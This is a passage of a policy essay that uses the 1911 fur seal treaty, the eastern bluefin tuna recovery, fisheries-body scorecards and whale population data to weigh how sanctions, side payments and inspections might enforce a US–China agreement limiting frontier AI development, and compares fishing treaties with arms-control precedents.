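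The most successful payment at sea is older than any of these penalties. Northern fur seals spend most of the year in the open Pacific and breed on a few islands, which in 1911 belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. On land, hunters could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because one breeding male mates with many females. Crews at sea shot any seal they saw. *The Northern Fur Seal* (Baker, Wilke and Baltzo, 1970) reports that 60% to 80% of the seals they caught were female, and that many others sank before the crews could recover them. According to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, shooting a nursing female in effect killed three seals, because her unborn pup died with her and the pup waiting ashore starved.

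Moving the whole hunt to land would therefore produce far more skins from the same herd, but they would all go to the countries that owned the islands. Canada had no breeding islands and Japan had only a small one, so neither would withdraw its sealing ships without getting something in return.

The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, which the four governments signed on 7 July 1911 (Britain signed for Canada), banned sealing at sea in the North Pacific and divided the land harvest like this:

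| Breeding islands | United States | Russia | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pribilof (American) | 70% | – | 15% | 15% |
| Commander (Russian) | – | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Robben (Japanese) | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

The sealers had to stop at once, but the herd would take years to recover. For the years in between, the United States paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance and kept some of their later skins as repayment. It also guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year, or $10,000 in any year when it allowed no commercial killing. It could suspend these payments if the American herd fell below 100,000 seals, so Canada and Japan had a reason to want a large herd.

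The treaty also let any party's navy seize an offending ship, though only the ship's own country could put the crew on trial. The parties closed their ports to sealing ships and refused to import skins without an official mark, which made sealing difficult for outsiders. Indigenous hunters could continue sealing from canoes carrying no more than five people, as long as they didn't use firearms or work under contract to anyone. That exemption was much harder to abuse than the whaling convention's research permits.

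The American herd numbered about 216,000 in 1912, though scientists later thought that count was too low. NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961) estimates that the herd took about 40 years to reach 1.5 million. By the 1960s, hunters on the American islands were killing 50,000 to 65,000 young males a year. From a harvest of 60,000, Canada and Japan each received 15%, or 9,000 skins, without sending out a ship.

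Congress also stopped commercial sealing on the American islands for five years from 1912, so the payments were not the only cause of the recovery. But a halt on land would have achieved little if crews at sea had kept shooting female seals.

The treaty lasted until Japan ended it in October 1941, complaining that the growing herd ate too many fish. In 1957 the same countries, with the Soviet Union in Russia's place, signed a new treaty that restored the 15% shares.

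Each side could retaliate if the other cheated. The island owners could have kept the skins if Canadian ships had returned to sea, and the ships could have gone back to sealing if the skins had stopped coming. Because the owners delivered the skins every year, they did not have to hand over the whole payment at the start and trust the ships to stay away.

### How the eastern bluefin came back

Bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic spawn in the Mediterranean, where boats with encircling nets can catch whole schools at once. The crews tow the fish to pens for fattening, and most of the meat ends up in Japan. In 2006, ICCAT's scientists advised a catch of around 15,000 tonnes, but its members set the 2007 limit at 29,500 tonnes. The scientists later estimated, from the number of boats and what each could catch, that fleets had taken about 61,000 tonnes in 2007, twice the limit and four times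 the advised catch.

ICCAT's *Report of the 2008 Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Stock Assessment Session* (2008) gave the members' recovery plan about a 50% chance of rebuilding the stock by 2023 if governments enforced it perfectly and as many young fish survived as in the 1990s. The scientists didn't expect perfect enforcement. Outside reviewers ICCAT had hired suggested suspending the fishery, according to Tag-A-Giant (2008), a bluefin research and conservation group. In November 2008 the members set catch limits of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, still almost 50% above the scientists' advice, and 19,950 tonnes for 2010. They also agreed on shorter seasons, more controls, and limits on the capacity of fleets and farms, according to EUbusiness.

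The following year, Monaco proposed a complete ban on international trade in Atlantic bluefin under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Japan bought roughly 80% of the catch, so a ban could have destroyed the business. ICCAT met in November 2009, four months before the CITES vote, and cut the 2010 limit from 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. It also shortened the season by a month for boats that use encircling nets, as RTTNews' *ICCAT Slashes Atlantic Blue Fin Tuna Fishing Quota* reports.

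In March 2010 the members of CITES rejected the ban by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions. Japan led the opposition and had said it would opt out if the ban passed. But ICCAT did not go back to its old limits.

| Year | Limit (tonnes) | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 29,500 | Estimated catch of 61,000 |
| 2009 | 22,000 | Monaco proposes the trade ban |
| 2010 | 13,500 | CITES rejects the ban |
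| 2011 | 12,900 | Lowest limit |
| 2018 | 28,200 | ICCAT replaces the recovery plan with an ordinary management plan |
| 2023–25 | 40,570 | First limits under a formula agreed in 2022 |
| 2026–28 | 48,403 | Current limit |

ICCAT (2025) announced the current limit for Atlantic bluefin tuna, a rise of 19.3%, and the EU's share is 25,164 tonnes, according to World Fishing's *ICCAT boosts EU bluefin tuna quota*. ICCAT's members now use a harvest strategy, according to SeafoodSource's *ICCAT adopts skipjack management procedure, increases Atlantic bluefin TAC*, but they still needed long, intense discussions to agree on the new limits. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern".

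The threat of a trade ban probably determined when the cuts came. In 2008 the members had the same scientific advice and largely ignored it. A year later, with Monaco's proposal pending, they cut their recently agreed limit by a third. The threat remained after the vote, because CITES would meet again in 2013 and a new collapse would have made a ban hard to resist. Public anger and pressure from the United States were also growing, so the proposal may not have been the only cause.

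A lower limit would have meant little if boats had kept catching 61,000 tonnes, so ICCAT put observers on the large net boats and in the farms, required documents for every shipment, and made governments match their fleets to their quotas. The EU helped pay for scrapping boats. Reported catches fell to around 10,000 tonnes by 2011. Some cheating continued. In 2018 Spanish police arrested 79 people over a smuggling network, and Europol estimated the illegal trade at 2,500 tonnes a year. That was about 9% of that year's limit, compared with an overcatch of more than 100% in 2007.

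The fleets were also lucky. Large numbers of bluefin hatched in the mid-2000s and survived. Eastern bluefin begin to spawn at about four years old, so these fish were maturing just as the cuts took effect. They probably explain why the stock recovered faster than the scientists had predicted. But at the 2007 rate of fishing, boats would have caught many of them before they could breed more than once or twice, so it seems fair to credit enforcement for the recovery itself.

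### Chips, cloud services and shared benefits

An AI agreement could use similar penalties and incentives with most countries. Scher and colleagues propose enforcing their draft treaty's controls on chips and chip-making equipment with economic sanctions and visa bans, using force only as a last resort. States that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

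Cutting off a country's supply of chips is a slow penalty, because the country keeps the chips it already has. If it normally replaces a fifth of them each year, it loses only about a fifth of its capacity in the first year, which may leave it plenty of time to finish a forbidden training run. Withdrawing cloud access takes effect the same day. If a country rents half its computing power from data centers in the United States, American companies could switch that half off, or reduce it in steps, and restore it when the country complied. This would also harm hospitals and businesses uninvolved in the violation, so governments might hesitate to withdraw access.

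These levers work only if a country supplies something it can then withhold. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has little left to threaten in that market, just as it had no fish left to withhold from Japan in 1988. A steady, limited supply of chips would give it more influence over China's future conduct than a complete ban. But it would also help China's AI industry, which American officials who think the present controls work will see as a serious drawback.

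Paying countries that are far behind to give up could be cheap. Suppose a country puts its chance of building a frontier AI company at 5%, values success at $100 billion and expects the attempt to cost $4 billion. The attempt is worth about $1 billion to it (0.05 × 100 − 4), so a billion dollars' worth of AI services might persuade it to give up. If its chance were 40%, the price would be $36 billion. China would be giving up a real chance at the lead, whereas Canada and Japan gave up a wasteful hunt that was shrinking every year.

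Paying in chips carries a risk that paying in sealskins did not, because the recipient could use the chips to train a forbidden model. Members could avoid this by paying in computing time at data centers in countries that inspectors already monitor. The recipient should also get some payment at the start, as Britain and Japan did in 1911, because it would have to stop its own projects long before it saw most of the benefits.

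Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last for decades. They estimate that if the United States and China stopped without restraining anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Sanctions would therefore have to start early and stay in place for a very long time, and the countries under them might come to resent them as Japan's officials resented American pressure over whaling.

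### Who could penalize the United States or China

In most of the fishing and whaling cases where penalties worked, a country or bloc with a large market imposed them on a much smaller country, such as Sri Lanka or the Faroe Islands. Neither the United States nor China would be the much smaller party in an agreement to slow AI.

Other countries have some power over both the United States and China, because no country can yet make the most advanced chips alone. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of the chips, and South Korean companies supply much of their memory. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan acted together, they could slow AI development in either country. But a joint embargo against the United States is hard to imagine, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American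 military protection. So far, it is Washington that has applied the pressure, persuading the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales to China.

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models that break its rules. For a company with $100 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, which would be painful but which the company might accept in exchange for a decisive lead. Losing access to the European market would hurt more, but given the EU's leniency toward the Chinese fishing fleet, it is doubtful that it would impose that penalty on the largest American companies.

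American companies have more to fear from American law. If Congress wrote the treaty's limits into law, prosecutors could take a violator to court, and campaign groups might sue the government for failing to act, as they did over whaling. But in the whaling case, the Supreme Court let the Secretary of Commerce decide whether Japan's conduct deserved certification. An administration that wanted to protect its own AI companies could use similar discretion. Chinese companies answer to the Communist Party, so their restraint would depend on its leaders continuing to want it.

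That leaves the two governments to penalize each other. The obvious response to a violation is to resume the race, but this increases the danger for everyone, and in the payoff model the threat deters cheating only if the other side detects the violation soon enough. A threat of military action is even less credible between nuclear powers. An attack on a data center in Nevada or Inner Mongolia could start a war, and each government would know that the other was reluctant to risk one.

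Trade restrictions offer a middle course. In October 2025, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year in a deal in which the United States lowered tariffs and postponed some of its own export restrictions. Each country had shown that it could hurt the other quickly without using military force.

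The two governments could tie this kind of trade to an AI limit, roughly as the fur seal treaty tied skins to restraint. Every three months, the United States might deliver chips for permitted AI services and China might deliver rare earths. If inspectors found a violation, the injured side could hold back its next delivery, and neither side would have risked more than three months' worth of goods. The arrangement would weaken over time, because China is building its own chip industry and the United States is opening its own mines. Once either succeeds, the other will have little left to withhold, as happened to the United States when its own boats were catching all the fish.

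## How well these agreements worked, and how far the comparison carries

The best-documented fisheries are often the ones where something went badly wrong, so cases such as mackerel and southern bluefin may make high-seas management look worse than it usually is. Several research groups have instead scored all the main treaty bodies or measured many stocks, and their verdicts range from outright failure to qualified success.

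### Scores on paper and in the water

Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly (2010), in *Failing the high seas*, were the first to compare all 18 RFMOs that then existed, counting the International Whaling Commission as one. They scored each body's written rules against 26 best practices, and the average score was 57%. The lowest-scoring area, at 43%, was allocation, which covered the treatment of new members and developing countries.

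They then applied two tests to 48 stocks managed by 14 of the bodies. The first was whether the stock was at least as large as the size that supports the biggest sustainable catch. The second was whether fleets were fishing no harder than a stock of that size could sustain. A stock earned three points for passing both tests, one for passing only one, and none for failing both. The average score was 49% of the maximum, and 32 of the 48 stocks failed at least one test.

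This scoring penalizes a body for damage that fleets did before it existed. The Donut Hole treaty scored 33% because its only stock, Bering Sea pollock, was depleted, even though the parties had stopped fishing it. A body that let its fleets overfish a plentiful stock would have scored the same. The Whaling Commission also scored 33%, which is what it would get if all nine stocks it was scored on were depleted but none were being overhunted. The scores describe the condition of the stocks around 2010 better than they describe how the stocks were being managed.

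Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly's conclusion that there was no connection between good rules and healthy stocks is too strong. The correlation across the 14 bodies was 0.45, below the roughly 0.53 needed for statistical significance, but a sample this small is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very close one.

A team led by Gabrielle Carmine repeated the exercise with 16 bodies and 100 questions, as Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025) reports. The average score for rules and practices was 45.5 out of 100. The questions were different this time, so the score doesn't mean the rules had become worse. On average, 56% of the stocks the bodies' fleets targeted were overexploited or collapsed in 2018. The team again found no significant link between the scores and the state of the stocks. One of its explanations is that good rules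 often take effect too late.

Five of the 100 practices were associated with healthier stocks, including cutting the catch limit after overfishing and banning the transfer of fish between ships at sea. Both links are plausible, but researchers who test 100 practices at the usual 5% threshold can expect about five links by chance alone, so these results need further study.

### The kinder verdicts

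In *Seventy years of tunas, billfishes, and sharks*, Juan-Jordá, Murua and colleagues followed 52 populations of 18 large ocean species from 1950 to 2019. They estimated each population's extinction risk year by year from how far its numbers had fallen over three generations. Average fishing pressure passed the sustainable level in 1993 and peaked in 2006. Extinction risk began to fall two years later. Tunas and billfishes (swordfish and marlins) recovered, while the risk to sharks kept rising.

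Southern bluefin tuna, which had the worst result in the 2010 study (0%), had one of the clearest recoveries. Juan-Jordá and colleagues put the chance that it was critically endangered at 76% in 2005 and zero by 2016, though it was still probably endangered. Fishing began to fall in 2006, the year the tuna's commission halved Japan's quota.

The widest survey, FAO's June 2026 report, covers 2,665 stocks and classes 62.4% of them as sustainably fished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). A year earlier the figure was 64.5% of 2,570 stocks, according to FNB News. The share is higher by weight, with 72.6% of the assessed catch coming from sustainable stocks, because managers look after large stocks better than small ones. Tunas do best, with just over 91% of stocks classed as sustainable, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's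 *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026). The Council certifies seafood, so it has an interest in showing that management works, but the numbers are FAO's.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Most tuna recoveries came too late for the 2010 study to record. FAO's test is also more lenient. FAO calls a stock overfished only if it is below 80% of the level that supports the largest sustainable catch, according to Down To Earth's *UNOC3*, so a stock at 90% passes FAO's test but fails the 2010 study's. FAO's total also includes many stocks in national waters, where one government can set the limit alone, so it does not measure how well treaties work.

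Results also vary widely around these averages. The share of sustainable stocks runs from 100% in the Antarctic to 45.7% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, according to MSC (2026), although both regions have treaty bodies. Manuel Barange, who directs FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that valuable stocks such as tuna attract money for research and management, while managing a cheap fish can cost more than its fishery can afford. He also said that poor management does more harm than illegal fishing, and the mackerel record supports this.

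### Which whales came back

Whale populations need decades to recover, and some have made very large recoveries. The first two rows below come from population models by Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues (2019) and Trevor Branch and colleagues (2004), and the other two come from North American surveys.

| Population | Before whaling | Low point | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpbacks, western South Atlantic | 27,000 | 450 in the 1950s | 25,000 by 2019 |
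| Blue whales, Antarctic | 239,000 | 360 in 1973 | 1,700 in 1996 |
| Gray whales, eastern North Pacific | Disputed | A few thousand at most | 27,000 in 2016; 13,000 in 2025 |
| Right whales, North Atlantic | Uncertain | Perhaps 100 | About 380 in 2024 |

The humpbacks are nearly back to their original number. The blue whale population was growing by about 7% a year, although that rate is very uncertain. Even if it has grown that fast for the thirty years since 1996, it would now be only about 14,000, or 6% of its original size.

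The other two populations show that a hunting ban may not be enough to protect whales even when whalers obey it. Gray whales recovered, but their numbers then fell by half within a decade, probably because their food in the Arctic became scarce. Governments have protected North Atlantic right whales from whalers since the 1930s, but ships still hit them and fishing gear entangles them. Whale numbers are therefore a poor measure of whether whalers kept to a treaty.

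### What the agreements caused

The earlier bans on hunting particular species, and the observers who made them effective, deserve more of the credit for the recovery of blue whales than the 1982 moratorium, which mainly kept fleets from coming back. Blue whales reached their low point in 1973, 13 years before the moratorium took effect. The Commission had protected them in the Antarctic in 1965, and international observers joined the factory ships in 1972, which stopped most of the illegal Soviet hunting. By 1986 minkes were the only whales that fleets still hunted commercially in the Antarctic.

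Scarcity also helped reduce whaling, because fleets that no rule had stopped left when too few whales remained. So did the cheap vegetable oils that replaced whale oil in margarine and soap after the Second World War. Kerosene had replaced whale oil in lamps in the second half of the nineteenth century, but whalers killed far more whales in the twentieth, because chemists had learned to harden the oil for margarine and soap. The British, Dutch and Norwegian companies, which depended heavily on oil, had left the Antarctic or nearly left it by 1970. Japan, which had a market for the meat, and the Soviet Union, whose crews worked to state targets, continued until the 1980s. This order would be hard to explain if the Commission's rules had been the main reason for leaving.

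Supporters of an AI agreement can't expect this kind of help, because demand for frontier models is growing and no substitute is about to make them unprofitable.

Another difficulty is that governments choose which treaties to sign. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway. The Arctic fishing agreement, which closed an area to fishing before any fishery existed there, is an example.

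Selection can also make treaties look worse than they are. Governments often create a fisheries body, or give it real powers, only after a stock has collapsed. A comparison of stocks may therefore find the strictest rules where stocks are most depleted, much as people in hospital are sicker than people outside it. This may partly explain why neither scoring study found a clear link between rules and results.

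The tuna study avoids some of these problems because the same boats catch both tunas and sharks. The tuna bodies had put limits on tunas and done much less for sharks, and fishing pressure on sharks remained about twice the sustainable level. Fuel was very expensive in 2008, which might have kept boats in port, but that should have reduced the pressure on sharks too. Sharks breed more slowly, so they would have recovered later in any case, but slow breeding can't explain why the fishing pressure on them stayed so high. Juan-Jordá and colleagues attribute the tuna and billfish recoveries to management, and this contrast is good evidence that they are right.

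### Is arms control a better guide?

Even if fishing treaties work reasonably well, they may be the wrong treaties to study. Frontier AI has civilian and military uses, may pose catastrophic risks, and is led by two great powers, so it seems much more like nuclear or chemical weapons than fishing. Most researchers who look for precedents start with those weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Finke's survey includes no fishing or whaling treaties.

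Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined five security agreements and a failure in each.

| Agreement | Power to inspect | What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspects sites and reports to the UN Security Council | Iran ran a secret nuclear program | An opposition group exposed it in 2002. Sanctions led to a deal in 2015, which the United States left in 2018. |
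| START nuclear treaties | The United States and Russia inspected each other | Russia halted inspections in 2022 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but both said they would keep to the limits on numbers. |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Short-notice inspections that no member may refuse | Syria used chemical weapons after joining | Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Russia protected it in the Security Council. |
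| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports | None | Russia blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods | Other members made their own export controls. |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | A secret Soviet program employed over 50,000 people | Defectors exposed it from 1989. |

Fisheries and whaling treaties offer a negotiator many of the same lessons as weapons treaties. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons for about as long as some fleets hid their catches, and insiders revealed both. In both fields, bodies that need every member's consent deadlock, and powerful states protect themselves and their friends from punishment.

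The START treaties, however, have no real counterpart in fishing. Two rival superpowers let each other's inspectors into military sites, and under the first treaty inspectors watched some facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The Soviet and Japanese observers on each other's whaling ships were a weak version of this, with much less at stake. For designing inspections of American and Chinese data centers, START is the precedent to study first.

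But successes like START are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to what inspections reveal. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal needs enough openness to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

In their model, a deal without inspectors can hold if δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k. Here k is the yearly cost of a secret weapons program, and λ is the probability that it succeeds in that year. G is how much more success would be worth to the cheat than a return to having no deal, and S is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. τ is the probability that spies and satellites notice a program that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the weight on next year's gains.

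The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, G = 60, S = 10 and k = 1, the right side is 4.7, and the deal holds only if τ is at least 44%. If spies and satellites would notice only one program in five, the deal holds only if the state admits inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the naval treaties between the world wars limited capital ships, such as battleships, more successfully than anything else. Spies could count these ships, so countries didn't have to open their dockyards to inspectors. A gigawatt data center is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but what happens inside it is easier to hide. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is widespread in both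 the armed forces and the economy. AI increasingly meets both conditions.

Fisheries are worth studying because they provide far more examples of bargaining. Sixteen bodies that meet every year for twenty years hold 320 rounds, many of them over several stocks. These rounds are not independent, because the same governments sit on many of the bodies, but researchers can still use them to compare how different rules work, which they can't do with five case studies. The competitors in fisheries are also mostly private companies that want to make money, under governments that want them to do well. Critics of the nuclear comparison, whom Hatz lists, object that private developers lead in AI and that people disagree about the danger, but fisheries negotiators are used to both conditions.

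Hatz also points out that a precedent can be useful without being similar, for instance by showing what would not work. This applies to fishing agreements as well as arms control. Fishing agreements are the better guide to dividing a limit, offsetting effort creep, restricting objections and exemptions, and admitting latecomers. Arms control is the better guide to inspecting a rival's secret sites and to what happens when a great power cheats.

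### Where AI differs from fishing

Four differences affect how much of the fishing record carries over.

| | At sea | Frontier AI | Effect on an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of players | Up to 89 governments in one body | Two main governments and a handful of companies | Easier to reach, easier to break |
| Speed | Fishing power grows by about 2% a year | The compute needed for a given result has halved every eight months or faster | Much harder |
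| Measurability | Catches can be weighed; stocks are estimated | Compute can be counted; danger can't | Easier to check, harder to set the limit |
| Military value | Very little | Potentially decisive | Harder to inspect, unless leaders are frightened enough |

An agreement among few parties takes much less bargaining, but if one quits, there may be nobody left to carry it on. Wasil and colleagues observe that two-party agreements avoid gridlock but can break down over unrelated events. Russia gave Western support for Ukraine as its reason for suspending New START, the last in the series of US-Russian nuclear arms treaties. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise disrupt an AI treaty between the US and China, even if both were complying with it.

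The difference in speed weakens the comparison most. Fishing for large ocean species kept rising for 13 years after it passed the sustainable level, and the tunas and billfishes still recovered. If the compute needed for a given AI capability kept halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 700,000 in 13 years. The trend may not last that long, but an AI body as slow as the bodies that manage tuna would be regulating obsolete technology. Most successes at sea also came after a stock had collapsed, when governments tightened the rules and waited for it to recover. Governments may not get a second attempt if the disaster is an AI that nobody can control.

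Inspectors can count chips more reliably than scientists can count fish, but this advantage is limited because there is less agreement on how much AI training is safe than on how many fish are safe to catch. The widest range in scientists' mackerel advice since 2010 was 529,000 to 672,000 tonnes, a difference of 27%. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals that would begin strict rules for AI training at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousand-fold range. The thresholds differ partly because some would trigger oversight and others would restrict training more severely, but also because nobody knows where the danger starts.

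The effect of a technology's military value depends on what leaders believe. Military value makes them want the technology and distrust inspectors, as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts. But governments accepted nuclear inspections they would otherwise have thought intolerable, which Finke attributes to their fear of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at a third or more. Finke assumes that leaders willing to negotiate an AI treaty would see AI as similarly dangerous. In that case arms control is the more hopeful precedent, because frightened governments may agree to more than fishing states ever have. President Trump's opposition to global rules suggests that he does not yet see AI that way, and a government that sees AI mainly as an industry to win will probably bargain over it much as fishing states bargain over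 mackerel.
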